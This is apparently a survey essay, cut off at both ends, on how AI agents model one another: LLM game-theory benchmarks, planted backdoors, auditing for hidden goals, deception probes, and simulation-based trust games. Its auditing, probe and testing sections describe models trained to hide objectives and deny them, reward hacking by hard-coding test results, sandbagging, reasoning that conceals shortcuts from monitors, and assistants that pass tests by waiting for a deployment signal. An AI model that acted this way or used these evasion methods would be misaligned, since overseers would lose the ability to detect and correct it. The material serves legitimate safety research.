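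GPT-4.1 earned only 0.37, but 0.56 when the researchers asked it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. Better prediction was only part of the reason such requests helped. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's model also earned more, although Gemini's predictions were worse than chance and DeepSeek's were no better than chance. Without the request, DeepSeek's model had shirked in almost 99 per cent of rounds, which made it very easy to catch, so merely varying its choices would have helped.

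The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2, much like de Weerd and colleagues' agents. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three levels. Its scores rose with the opponent's level, whereas people's fell slightly. It also adjusted its own depth of reasoning to suit each opponent, while people did not reliably adjust to the level-2 program. However, people had only three seconds to choose.

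Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested greater depths of reasoning. They first pointed out that some games cannot reveal a player's depth. Suppose two players each claim items from a shared pool, and both get nothing if their claims overlap. A level-0 player claims some bundle, a level-1 player claims the rest, and a level-2 player claims the original bundle. An observer who sees that claim cannot tell whether the player reasoned two steps or none. Zhang and Sarkar therefore used games in which every depth up to at least nine leads to a different move.

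Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B faced opponents at levels 0 to 9. The models sometimes received a description of the opponent's level and otherwise had to infer it from 30 past moves. The table shows the range of scores across the four models.

| Game | Correct when told the level | Correct when inferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Modified version of the 11–20 game | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
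| Five-player version | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum by making demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Sonnet had the lowest score in each game when told the level, because beyond level 4 it calculated each step correctly but usually stopped one step short. The other three models mostly reasoned accurately well beyond the about four levels that people reach. When they had to infer the level, the past moves were enough to identify it, so pooling does not explain the low scores in the last two games.

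Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found a similar weakness in a newer model, GPT-5.4. The model played hide-and-seek, a repeated version of matching pennies, against programs whose beliefs the researchers could see. It chose the better action in 36 of 54 decisions when it had only the record of play, and in 52 when the researchers told it what the opponent currently expected it to do. When it had to estimate that expectation itself, its average error was larger than if it had always answered "50 per cent".

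In the same study, larger models did not reliably play better. Against a level-2 opponent, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024, lost an average of 4.9 points per 50-round match as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion version lost 13.0 and 16.1. Tossing a coin would have broken even on average. More reasoning effort did not consistently help other models either. Training on examples of good moves turned a 7-billion version's average loss of 13.5 points as seeker into a gain of 2.3. This improvement does not show that the model understood its opponent better, because a similarly trained copy still reported its opponent's beliefs less accurately than a constant answer of 50 per cent would have.

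### Poker and Werewolf

Winning at poker doesn't prove that a system can model other agents either. Specialised programs beat top professionals in the 2010s mainly by approximating an equilibrium strategy, which doesn't require a model of the particular opponent. Such a program also beat every language model tested in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), including GPT-4o and o4-mini, though the larger models could still exploit opponents that strayed from equilibrium.

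*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave ten leading models of February 2026 a better chance to learn about each other. The models played two-player poker in runs of 100 hands, saw both players' cards after every hand and kept the full record of the run. Across 900,000 hands, GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 times the larger compulsory bet per 100 hands, and OpenAI's older o3 came second. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model at chess, lost 15.2 times that bet per 100 hands. Skill at playing against others therefore did not consistently rise with newer models or with skill at other games.

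In *Readable Minds* (2026), autonomous poker agents developed detailed models of their opponents, and used them to deceive, only when they could keep notes from earlier play. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a specialised agent that learned from past hands to exploit several kinds of weak player while remaining competitive against equilibrium strategies.

In the game Werewolf, players hide which side they want to win, whereas poker players hide their cards but openly want to win chips. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. The two highest-rated models in Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' 31,472 games, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, did well both as werewolves and as their opponents. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. The models that were better at reading hidden intentions also seem to have been better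 at hiding their own.

Evidence from earlier models fits this. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-3 failed at deception even in simple scenarios, while GPT-4 was capable of it. In Hoodwinked, another game with a hidden killer, killers controlled by GPT-4 escaped more often than those controlled by smaller models. However, *MINDGAMES* (2026) warns that a high rank in Secret Mafia, its own game of this type, may reflect how well a model coped with other players' errors as much as its strategic skill.

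### Which limits are likely to last

Most of these failures look temporary. The system often had the information it needed, in a story, in 30 past moves or in its own internal activity, but failed to use it. Adding a lookup program or a memory, or asking the system to predict first, often improved the results. Neither Rice's theorem nor Foster and Young's result prevents a better system from doing this work without help, and GPT-5's results against people suggest that models can improve quickly at some of it.

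If a player who reasons two steps makes the same claim as a player who does not reason, an observer who sees only that claim cannot tell them apart, however capable the observer is. More capability also would not help a hide-and-seek player predict an opponent who chooses by tossing a coin.

The games also leave out most of what the six-step argument is about, because the researchers usually told the models the opponent's goal and left them to work out its cards, beliefs or depth of reasoning. Werewolf hides players' goals, but every player knows the two possible goals and how many players have each. A modeller facing an unfamiliar agent would have no list of possible goals, and the agent could wait far longer than the length of a game before acting on its goal.

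## Looking inside an agent for a hidden goal, 2022 to 2026

If an agent never acts on a goal during a game, its play won't reveal that goal, but its internals might. In an AI model, these are its *weights*, the numbers set during training, and its *activations*, the numbers it calculates while working on a particular input. Inspecting them could distinguish agents that behave alike. For example, Højmark and colleagues' method could not show why a model seeks its grader's approval, but models with different motives might reach the same answer through different calculations. How much inspection helps depends on how well an agent can hide such differences and whether it has one definite goal to find.

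### Behaviour that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays a company to train a program for approving or rejecting loans. The program is accurate, but the company has built in a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few digits. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank may have no practical way to discover the backdoor.

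One of their constructions uses a *digital signature*, a string of digits that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message. The altered program treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the program gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. To find even one application on which the two programs differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. A tester who could read the code might notice the signature checker, which this construction doesn't hide, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

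Another construction, for certain simple networks that start from random numbers, hides the mechanism itself from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and replaces the random numbers with others that look just as random but contain a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input then flips the network's answer.

| What the tester sees | Models covered | What must be hard |
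|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Any classifier | Reversing a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to undo |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions |
| Weights and training data | Random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common building block | Finding a planted group of fully connected points in a large random network |

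The models in the last two rows are very different from a modern language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) addresses the more general case, for models that a developer has deliberately scrambled to hide how they work. A cautious partner could refuse to rely on a scrambled model.

These results favour the hider even against a much more capable searcher. Suppose a key is 128 bits long and nothing works better than trying every possible key. A searcher that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Adding 20 bits to the key would cancel out a millionfold increase in the searcher's speed. The side with less computing power can therefore win easily, unlike in Lewis and Richardson's dispute with Scriven, where the side with more won. Unlike Rice's theorem, the result also applies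 to particular programs, which no checker could tell from clean ones in a reasonable time.

The proofs concern a planted backdoor that responds only to a key. A thief who waits for the owner to go away responds to something a tester could imitate. The results show that a model can carry behaviour that nobody will find, but not that a goal that developed during ordinary training would be as well hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest defences that don't require finding the backdoor. The bank could demand proof that the company followed the agreed procedure with random numbers it did not choose. This works when the company supplies only computing power, but is much harder when it also supplies the expertise.

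### When the assumptions fail

Nobody has proved that the problems in the table are hard. Cryptographers trust them because many attempts to solve them efficiently have failed, and AI systems have started to make better attempts. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement that December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

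Neither finding refutes Goldwasser and colleagues. Their signature construction works with essentially any scheme, so a hider could switch to one that is still secure. The December weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and are unrelated to Anthropic's work on lattices, the subject of the assumption in the table's middle row. That work produced a quantum algorithm that is faster in theory, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses, according to an Anthropic statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

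Still, a problem that is hard for every known method may not be hard for a much better mathematician. The hider's advantage is secure only if the problem is really hard, and the hider can't check this either. The advantage also has to last, because a searcher that keeps a copy of the weights can try again whenever someone finds a better method.

### Auditing models for hidden behaviour

Researchers have also tested auditors against models that hide something without using cryptography. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded, and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of people who investigated the model without knowing the objective found it. Auditors had less success in another 2025 game, run by Taylor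 and colleagues, where they could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming when they had access only to outputs.

People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. One behaviour was to favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and, in most runs, use one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

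| Tool, besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts that fix the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or changed activations raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the others, they made little difference or lowered it slightly. Success also depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs with the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent with the hardest.

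The auditor detected one model's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers with a tool that had the model write users' messages. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the auditor to compare how it treated people from different companies. With this tool, the auditor identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version of the model. The auditor rarely noticed it by chatting with the model, and none of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped.

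In other cases the auditor had the evidence but missed its meaning. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool for reading activations picked out features connected with competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. The tool meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have.

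A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, would probably do better. But the test was generous, since one right guess in ten was enough. Behaviours implanted by narrow training may also leave clearer traces than ones that develop gradually. Many of the 14 behaviours are also habits rather than goals. An auditor that finds a model flatters people still doesn't know whether its goal is to please them or to gain influence over them, and these goals could lead to very different behaviour later.

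### Probes for lies

Once an auditor has a hypothesis, a *probe* can help check it. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, using labelled examples, and then apply to new cases. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) describes early probes tested on deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on a much larger and more varied set of examples. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained statements that contradicted something established earlier in the conversation. They then tested whether the probes also worked when nothing in the conversation revealed the lie.

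For this test, the researchers used eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. A model lied when asked about its own goal, but its similar denial was true when it was asked about a goal it didn't have. The researchers measured how often a probe gave a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen true answer, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The results ranged from 90.4 to 99.7 per cent for five of the models, and were 81 and 83 per cent for two others and 63 per cent for the last.

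This is the best evidence here that access to internals can distinguish agents that send the same signal. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, but only one was lying. A probe of their activations told them apart with a score of 99.5 per cent. The researchers also tested a method that did not use activations. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "no" and "yes". Across the eight models, this method had a median score of 91.3 per cent, against 90.8 for the probe.

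A probe also works only if somebody asks about the right goal. On the model where it worked best, the probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the honest denials. Suppose that model has one of 1,000 possible goals, and denies having each of them when an auditor asks. The probe would probably flag the real goal and about 20 others, and the auditor could investigate them all. If the real goal were not on the list, the probe would still flag about 20 goals, all of them wrong.

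The 63 per cent score came from a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues found evidence that, when they asked the model about this goal, it did not believe it had it. The score rose to 93 per cent once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. A lie detector can't find a goal that an agent doesn't know it has, which is the advantage Trivers saw in self-deception.

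Probes also did well at monitoring agents that had secret instructions alongside an ordinary task. In one set of 14 scenarios, the best probe scored 98.7 per cent, compared with 97.7 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Running a probe takes far less computing power than having another large model read everything. However, the researchers had given these agents their secret task, so the experiment shows that probes can catch an agent carrying out a hidden plan, but it doesn't show that they can find a goal before the agent acts on it.

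### What the scores measure

A detector may learn something that merely accompanies lying in its training examples. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes that were nearly perfect on clean data did no better than guessing on a 27-billion-parameter model when the writing style changed. Probes trained on varied styles reached 98.3 per cent on unfamiliar ones. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier probes raised false alarms about honest answers, and that probes aimed at specific kinds of deception did better.

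Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained whole models to recognise their own lies. The detectors scored 95 per cent on the kinds of lie they had trained on but only 70 to 75 per cent on new kinds, and combining more kinds in training did not help. Hollinsworth and colleagues' broader collection may explain why their probes transferred better, though the two teams also used different models and methods. Larger models did well in Hopkins and colleagues' tests without special training, and one scored 98 to 99 per cent when asked about the lies.

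It is also unclear which examples should count as lies. Hopkins and colleagues summarise several objections that Smith and colleagues raised in 2025. A stick insect gives other animals a false belief without planning to, and a model that agrees with a user's mistake may be reacting automatically too. A model playing a company spokesman may be acting a part, or the prompt may have changed what it believes. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model review their labels, about a quarter changed. If the labels are doubtful, a detector's high score shows only that its output matches the labellers' judgements.

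Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by looking only for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. Their probes are therefore not designed to catch statements that are true but misleading. The shop assistant who plans to rob the till would also get past any lie detector, as long as nobody asked him about it.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an intention to deceive may appear there before any harm is done. In October 2026 Google reported on a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent while the terms for them became 61 per cent less frequent, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4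 per cent.

If a model that takes no shortcut never mentions one, then reasoning with no mention of a shortcut would have cut the odds that the model had taken one by a factor of about nine at the start of that run, but by a factor of less than three at the end. An admission is still good evidence of a shortcut, but the lack of one has become much weaker evidence that the model took none. Mowshowitz, in a commentary on Google's report called *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that the finished model's reasoning is readable by default but that monitoring it does not always work. The model does worse on hard tasks when it avoids the monitor, so its written reasoning may be most informative on those tasks.

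Training against a lie detector carries a similar risk. *The Deception Problem* (2026), a FAR.AI newsletter, describes models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and came to treat cheating as honest. The same approach produced honest models under other training conditions. A detector may therefore become less accurate after training, and developers need to test it again on evidence that was not used in the training.

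### A system with more than one goal

So far the auditor has been looking for a goal that belongs to the whole model. Hollinsworth and colleagues built one of their eight models to have a goal that depended on the type of customer. If its instructions identified the user as a business customer, it responded to questions about computer chips by steering the user towards renting from Bird Labs, an invented company, and denied doing so. It behaved like the original model if the instructions identified the user as a free customer.

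The probe scored 99.7 per cent at detecting the model's denials to business customers. When the model gave the same denial to free customers, the score fell to 75 per cent, and the setting that had caught 94 per cent of the denials to businesses caught only 2 per cent. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for each type of customer, and that the persona free customers meet in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe made no mistake, but an auditor posing as a free customer would have cleared a model that misleads businesses.

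The researchers deliberately trained this division into the model, so the experiment does not show how common such divisions are, but it does show that there may be no single answer to what a system wants. Lewis's compulsive thief is a similar human case.

A modeller can still describe such a system accurately by saying which aims it pursues under which conditions, such as "promotes Bird Labs to business customers and nobody else". But the modeller has to discover the conditions as well as the aims, and the weights and activations don't contain a list of the conditions. Someone deciding whether to rely on the system also needs to know which persona will be active when it matters, and that may depend on the wording of an instruction that nobody has written yet.

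## When only one side can simulate the other, 2023 to 2026

A business that wants to know how a system will treat it could run a copy of the system with the same instructions and watch what it does. This is a form of *simulation*, which means running or analysing a copy of another agent to learn what it will do before acting oneself. Simulation can predict a decision without identifying the goals behind it. In a program equilibrium, each player's program can examine the other's code without reducing its own payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a less equal arrangement, in which only one player can simulate the other, and doing so reduces its payoff.

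### A $7,000 check

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI to invest it. If the AI does its job, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble could instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. The table shows the gains in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
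|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts Bobble, it gains more by stealing, so she walks out. To win her over, Bobble shares part of the AI's code. Alice can then hire a programmer for $7,000 to run a copy of the AI in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and learn what it will do. If she does, she trusts the AI only when the copy cooperates.

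Even now, Bobble would not always cooperate. If Alice were sure of Bobble's cooperation, she would save the $7,000 and trust blindly, and Bobble would then do better to steal. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues found, each side varies its choices at exactly the rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing.

Let d be the probability that Bobble, the AI, steals from Alice. Her average gain is 25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 if she simulates. The two are equal when 100d = 7, so d must be 7 per cent. If Bobble stole less often, simulating would cost more than the losses it prevented, and Alice would stop doing it. If Bobble stole more often, she would never trust blindly, and no theft would succeed.

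How often Alice simulates the AI depends on Bobble's payoffs. An honest AI earns Bobble $25,000 whether or not she simulates it. A dishonest one earns Bobble $150,000 if she trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates it. Bobble earns the same on average from either AI when Alice trusts blindly one time in six (25/150), so she simulates five times in six. On average, Alice then gains $25,000 × 0.93 − $7,000 = $16,250, and Bobble gains $25,000. Without simulation, both would get nothing.

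If the price of a check fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times in six, because Bobble's gains from honesty and theft would not change. But Bobble would defect only 1 per cent of the time, and Alice's average gain would rise to $23,750. At a price of $20,000, Bobble would defect 20 per cent of the time and Alice would gain nothing, so she would never simulate above that price.

The old outcome also remains possible. If the AI defects more than 72 per cent of the time, a $7,000 check costs Alice more than it earns her on average, so she walks out without checking. Bobble then gets nothing, regardless of what the AI would have done, and so has no reason to change.

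Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation can help both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player. In such games, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to a move in advance. Except in games with certain ties in the payoffs, simulation then creates an equilibrium that is better for both, provided it takes few enough resources.

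### Games in which simulation helps one player or neither

In a zero-sum game, simulation can only help the simulator. For example, two players each pick a number from 1 to 10, and the target pays the simulator 1 if the numbers match and receives 1 if they don't. The target wins nine times in ten without simulation, but always loses if the simulator can run a simulation that takes little compute.

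In other games, simulation can help only the target. The simulator's payoff comes first in this table:

| | Target plays left | Target plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Simulator plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the target whatever the simulator does, so without simulation the simulator plays down and gets 2, while the target gets 1. If the simulator is likely to simulate the target, the target can play right, knowing that a simulator who sees this will play up. When simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the simulator simulates half the time and plays up without simulating the other half, while the target plays right 95 per cent of the time. The target's average payoff rises from 1 to 2, and the simulator's falls from 2 to 0.95. The old equilibrium still exists, but it disappears if somebody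 pays the simulator to simulate.

The simulator loses here because its ability to see the target's choice lets the target commit itself. The same can happen in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who always sees the other's choice first has to swerve if the other has chosen to drive straight. Press and Dyson's extortioner, which had "gone to lunch", gained similarly from being unable to respond.

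Simulation can also harm both players if their cooperation depends on privacy. Kovařík and colleagues describe two people who could start a business together and earn 100 each. The second partner would put her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. There are 456,976 such passwords, and a wrong guess would send the first partner to jail, so he wouldn't try. But if he can easily simulate her choice, he will learn the password and take the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100. He would be better off if he couldn't simulate her, but a promise not to do so would not reassure her.

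In some games, both players do best when the price of simulation is above zero but not prohibitive. Kovařík and colleagues constructed a game that is unfair to the simulator if it never simulates the target, and unfair to the target if it always does. Either player can refuse to play, so both can gain only if the price leads the simulator to simulate some of the time.

### Learning the odds but not the draw

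So far the simulator has learned the target's exact move, including the result of any random choice. An agent with its own physical source of randomness, such as a quantum device, could keep that result private. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a simulator that learns only the probabilities. Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against a robot that Bob has sent. If the robot picks its move with a built-in random number generator, simulation shows only that each move has a probability of one third. If Bob instead picks at random from three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, simulation reveals the move, because Alice can simulate the robot but not Bob.

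In their trust game, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, with which it can make a profit of $40,000. If it cooperates, she and Bob get $20,000 each. If it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. Simulation costs $2,000. Imagine that Bob starts with a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and Alice would still trust it after seeing the odds. He can keep lowering the odds until trusting the robot is worth nothing to her. If it cooperates with probability p, her average gain in thousands of dollars is

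20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100,

which reaches zero at p = 100/120, about 83.3 per cent. One might expect Bob to stop at 102/120, or 85 per cent, where Alice just recovers her fee. But when she decides whether to trust the robot, she has already spent the fee, and walking out won't bring it back. By going down to 83.3 per cent, Bob raises his own average gain from $20,000 to about $33,300.

Alice now loses $2,000 whenever she simulates, so she stops. Bob then does best with a robot that always defects, and Alice walks out. This is the only equilibrium outcome, however small the fee. Alice could learn the robot's policy exactly by simulating, but she would gain nothing, because Bob can set the odds so that she gets none of the profit.

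Economists had found a similar problem in competitions where one side moves first. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, compared lobbying with the long jump. A pressure group can pay to find out how much a rival has spent on lobbying, but not how effective the spending will be. In equilibrium it can already calculate what the rival will spend, so it won't pay anything to look, and the rival gains nothing by moving first. In the long jump, the distance a competitor jumped depends partly on luck, so it is worth paying a little to see, and the advantage of moving first survives. Bob's odds are like the lobbyist's spending, and the robot's actual move is like the length of the jump.

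Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, replied that real people are never completely certain what others will do. Any doubt about someone's preferences or rationality can make it worthwhile to observe them, which restores the value of commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* likewise finds that commitment regains its value when players are not fully rational.

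A variation on Bob's game shows how this could work. Suppose a fifth of robot owners are honest and send only robots that always cooperate. In one equilibrium, 78 per cent of all robots cooperate with a probability of 83.3 per cent, and 2 per cent always defect. Alice simulates the robot two times in three and otherwise trusts it without simulating it. She gains $2,000 on average, all because of the honest owners, while each dishonest owner gains $33,300. If fewer than one owner in ten were honest, she would do better to walk out.

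### The option of partial trust

Trust can also recover if Alice has the option to trust the robot only partly. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, she could secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks, which would reduce both the profit and the amount the robot could steal.

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
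| **Robot defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Bob can no longer lower the odds to 83.3 per cent, because Alice would switch to partial trust before then. She switches when

20p − 100(1 − p) = 10p − 25(1 − p),

which gives p = 75/85, or about 88.2 per cent. (The paper prints the fraction as (100 − 25)/(20 − 10) and the result as 88.3 per cent, apparently a misprint.) At that point Bob averages about $29,400 from full trust but would get only $11,800 from partial trust, so he has good reason to stop. Alice averages about $5,900 before the fee, which makes simulation worth paying for.

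As in the game with Bobble, some dishonesty has to remain or Alice would stop simulating. With a fee of $2,000, Bob sends the 88.2 per cent robot 92 per cent of the time and one that always defects 8 per cent of the time. Alice simulates about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise gives partial trust. She gains about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200. Without simulation, both would get nothing.

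Alice has to keep her level of trust secret. Otherwise, Bob could program the robot to steal whenever it saw that she had trusted it only partially. Partial trust would then be useless to her, and Bob could lower the odds to 83.3 per cent again. Kovařík and colleagues proved more generally that if the target sees the simulator's move before acting, and never chooses a response when another would be better for both, then letting the simulator learn the target's probabilities adds no equilibrium that is better for both.

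They also proved that partial trust helps in a class of games, provided that some lesser degree of trust offers a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does, and that the target values full trust highly enough. The first condition holds here because partial trust has Alice risk 25 to gain 10, instead of 100 to gain 20. Another theorem shows that simulation can also help players who must agree on a joint project before the question of trust arises, if they prefer different projects and the simulator walking out would hurt the target enough.

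Private randomness helps both players in the password game. If the second partner picks her password at random, a simulator that sees only probabilities cannot steal it, and she can safely join the business. Kovařík and colleagues used this to construct games in which both players benefit when the simulator learns the probabilities of the target's moves, but not when it learns the exact move. A partner may therefore prefer an inspector who can check its policy without seeing its secrets to one who can see everything.

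No simple rule identifies the games that simulation improves. Kovařík and colleagues proved that it is *NP-hard* to determine whether learning a target's probabilities adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, or even for one. A fast method that worked for every game would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Small games like those above can still be solved by hand. The 2023 paper also found that when simulation lowers the simulator's payoff only slightly and reveals the exact move, the equilibria of almost any game with randomly drawn payoffs are easy to compute.

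### When the copy knows it is a copy

These results depend on the copy behaving like the original. But Bobble might give Alice fake code, or change the AI after she has checked it. A capable AI might also recognise the sandbox. If the copy cooperates there and the original then steals, Alice loses $107,000, including the fee.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much this matters with a company that tests an AI coding assistant. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if it finds no sabotage, releases the assistant for 10,000 tasks. Before testing, the company sees a 50 per cent chance that the assistant wants to plant security flaws. The table shows how such an assistant would do under three assumptions.

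| A malicious assistant | Chance of passing every test | Average flaws planted if released | Chance that an assistant that passed is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants flaws in 1% of tasks, whatever happens | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Plans ahead, but can't tell tests from real tasks | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Plans ahead, and can always tell | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

In the second case, the assistant's best strategy is to plant a flaw in about one task in a thousand. Testing catches the assistant more often than not, and limits how often it plants flaws if it passes. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes similar problems, in which an agent that can't tell simulation from reality has to behave well in every simulated round before the simulator will deploy it. In the third case, testing achieves nothing.

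An assistant could defeat the tests without being able to recognise them. Suppose it expects that, after its release, it will probably see a clear sign that could never appear in a test. It can then behave well until it sees that sign, so it would pass every test, however many were run. Duclaux and colleagues make the related point that an agent can change its behaviour undetected on any input the testers did not try.

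Many simulators have no copy of the other agent to run. The negotiating system in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) gives a language model the record of the negotiation so far and asks it to reply as the opponent would. When the model is unsure, its instructions are to "be optimistic and assume the best outcome" for the side it is helping. This may be useful for exploring offers, but it would be dangerous for Alice. If a partner has never stolen before, there is no record of how it steals, so an optimistic simulator would predict that the partner will stay honest.

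Partners who deal with each other repeatedly can check on each other less. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as a decision to monitor a partner less, and finds that such trust promotes cooperation most when the temptation to defect is strong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that simulation can in theory reduce the losses from mistrust, but that researchers had yet to study it with strategic agents in the real world. The figures for Alice's gains are therefore only theoretical.

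### Who has to read whom

Alice could rely on Bobble's AI because she, the one with money to lose, could simulate it. Suppose instead that Bobble can simulate Alice but she can't simulate its AI. If the simulation shows that she will trust the AI, Bobble gets 150 by stealing and 25 by being honest. If it shows that she will walk out, Bobble gets nothing either way. Bobble therefore has no reason to be honest whatever it learns, and would pay nothing for the simulation. Alice can work this out, so she walks out, just as she would if neither could simulate the other.

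Cooperation depends on whether the party that has to trust can read the party that could betray it. An AI lender that could foresee which borrowers would repay might lend to honest people whom every bank turns away, and both sides would benefit. But if the same AI asked those people to invest their savings with it, its ability to read them would give them no reason to trust it. Gauthier's condition implies the same, because it makes an agent's reason for restraint depend on how well others can read that agent.

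The weaker party could pay to simulate the stronger one, but the price may be too high. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* points out that the cost of simulating an AI's code depends on how powerful the simulating agent is and what auditing arrangements exist. In the game with Bobble, a check was worth at most $20,000 to Alice. A stronger agent that wants her business could make itself easier to analyse or pay part of the cost. Kovařík and colleagues doubt this could make simulation completely free, because even if Bob paid Alice to check his robot, she would be tempted to do it carelessly and keep some of the money.

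Strong agents that can read each other may also create a problem for people who can read neither. Developers sometimes have one AI system check another's work, and Duclaux and colleagues warn that the two might collude. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, transparency made cooperation possible, and that cooperation represented such collusion. They therefore suggest that developers may need to control how much these systems can learn about each other.

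## Whether agreements hold between unequal agents, the debate up to 2026

People who can neither read nor simulate a stronger agent may still have to make agreements with it. Even if each side had a perfect model of the other's goals, their agreements could still fail. Political scientists have long studied this problem among countries, which may understand each other's aims but have no higher authority to enforce their treaties.

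### Why rational parties fight

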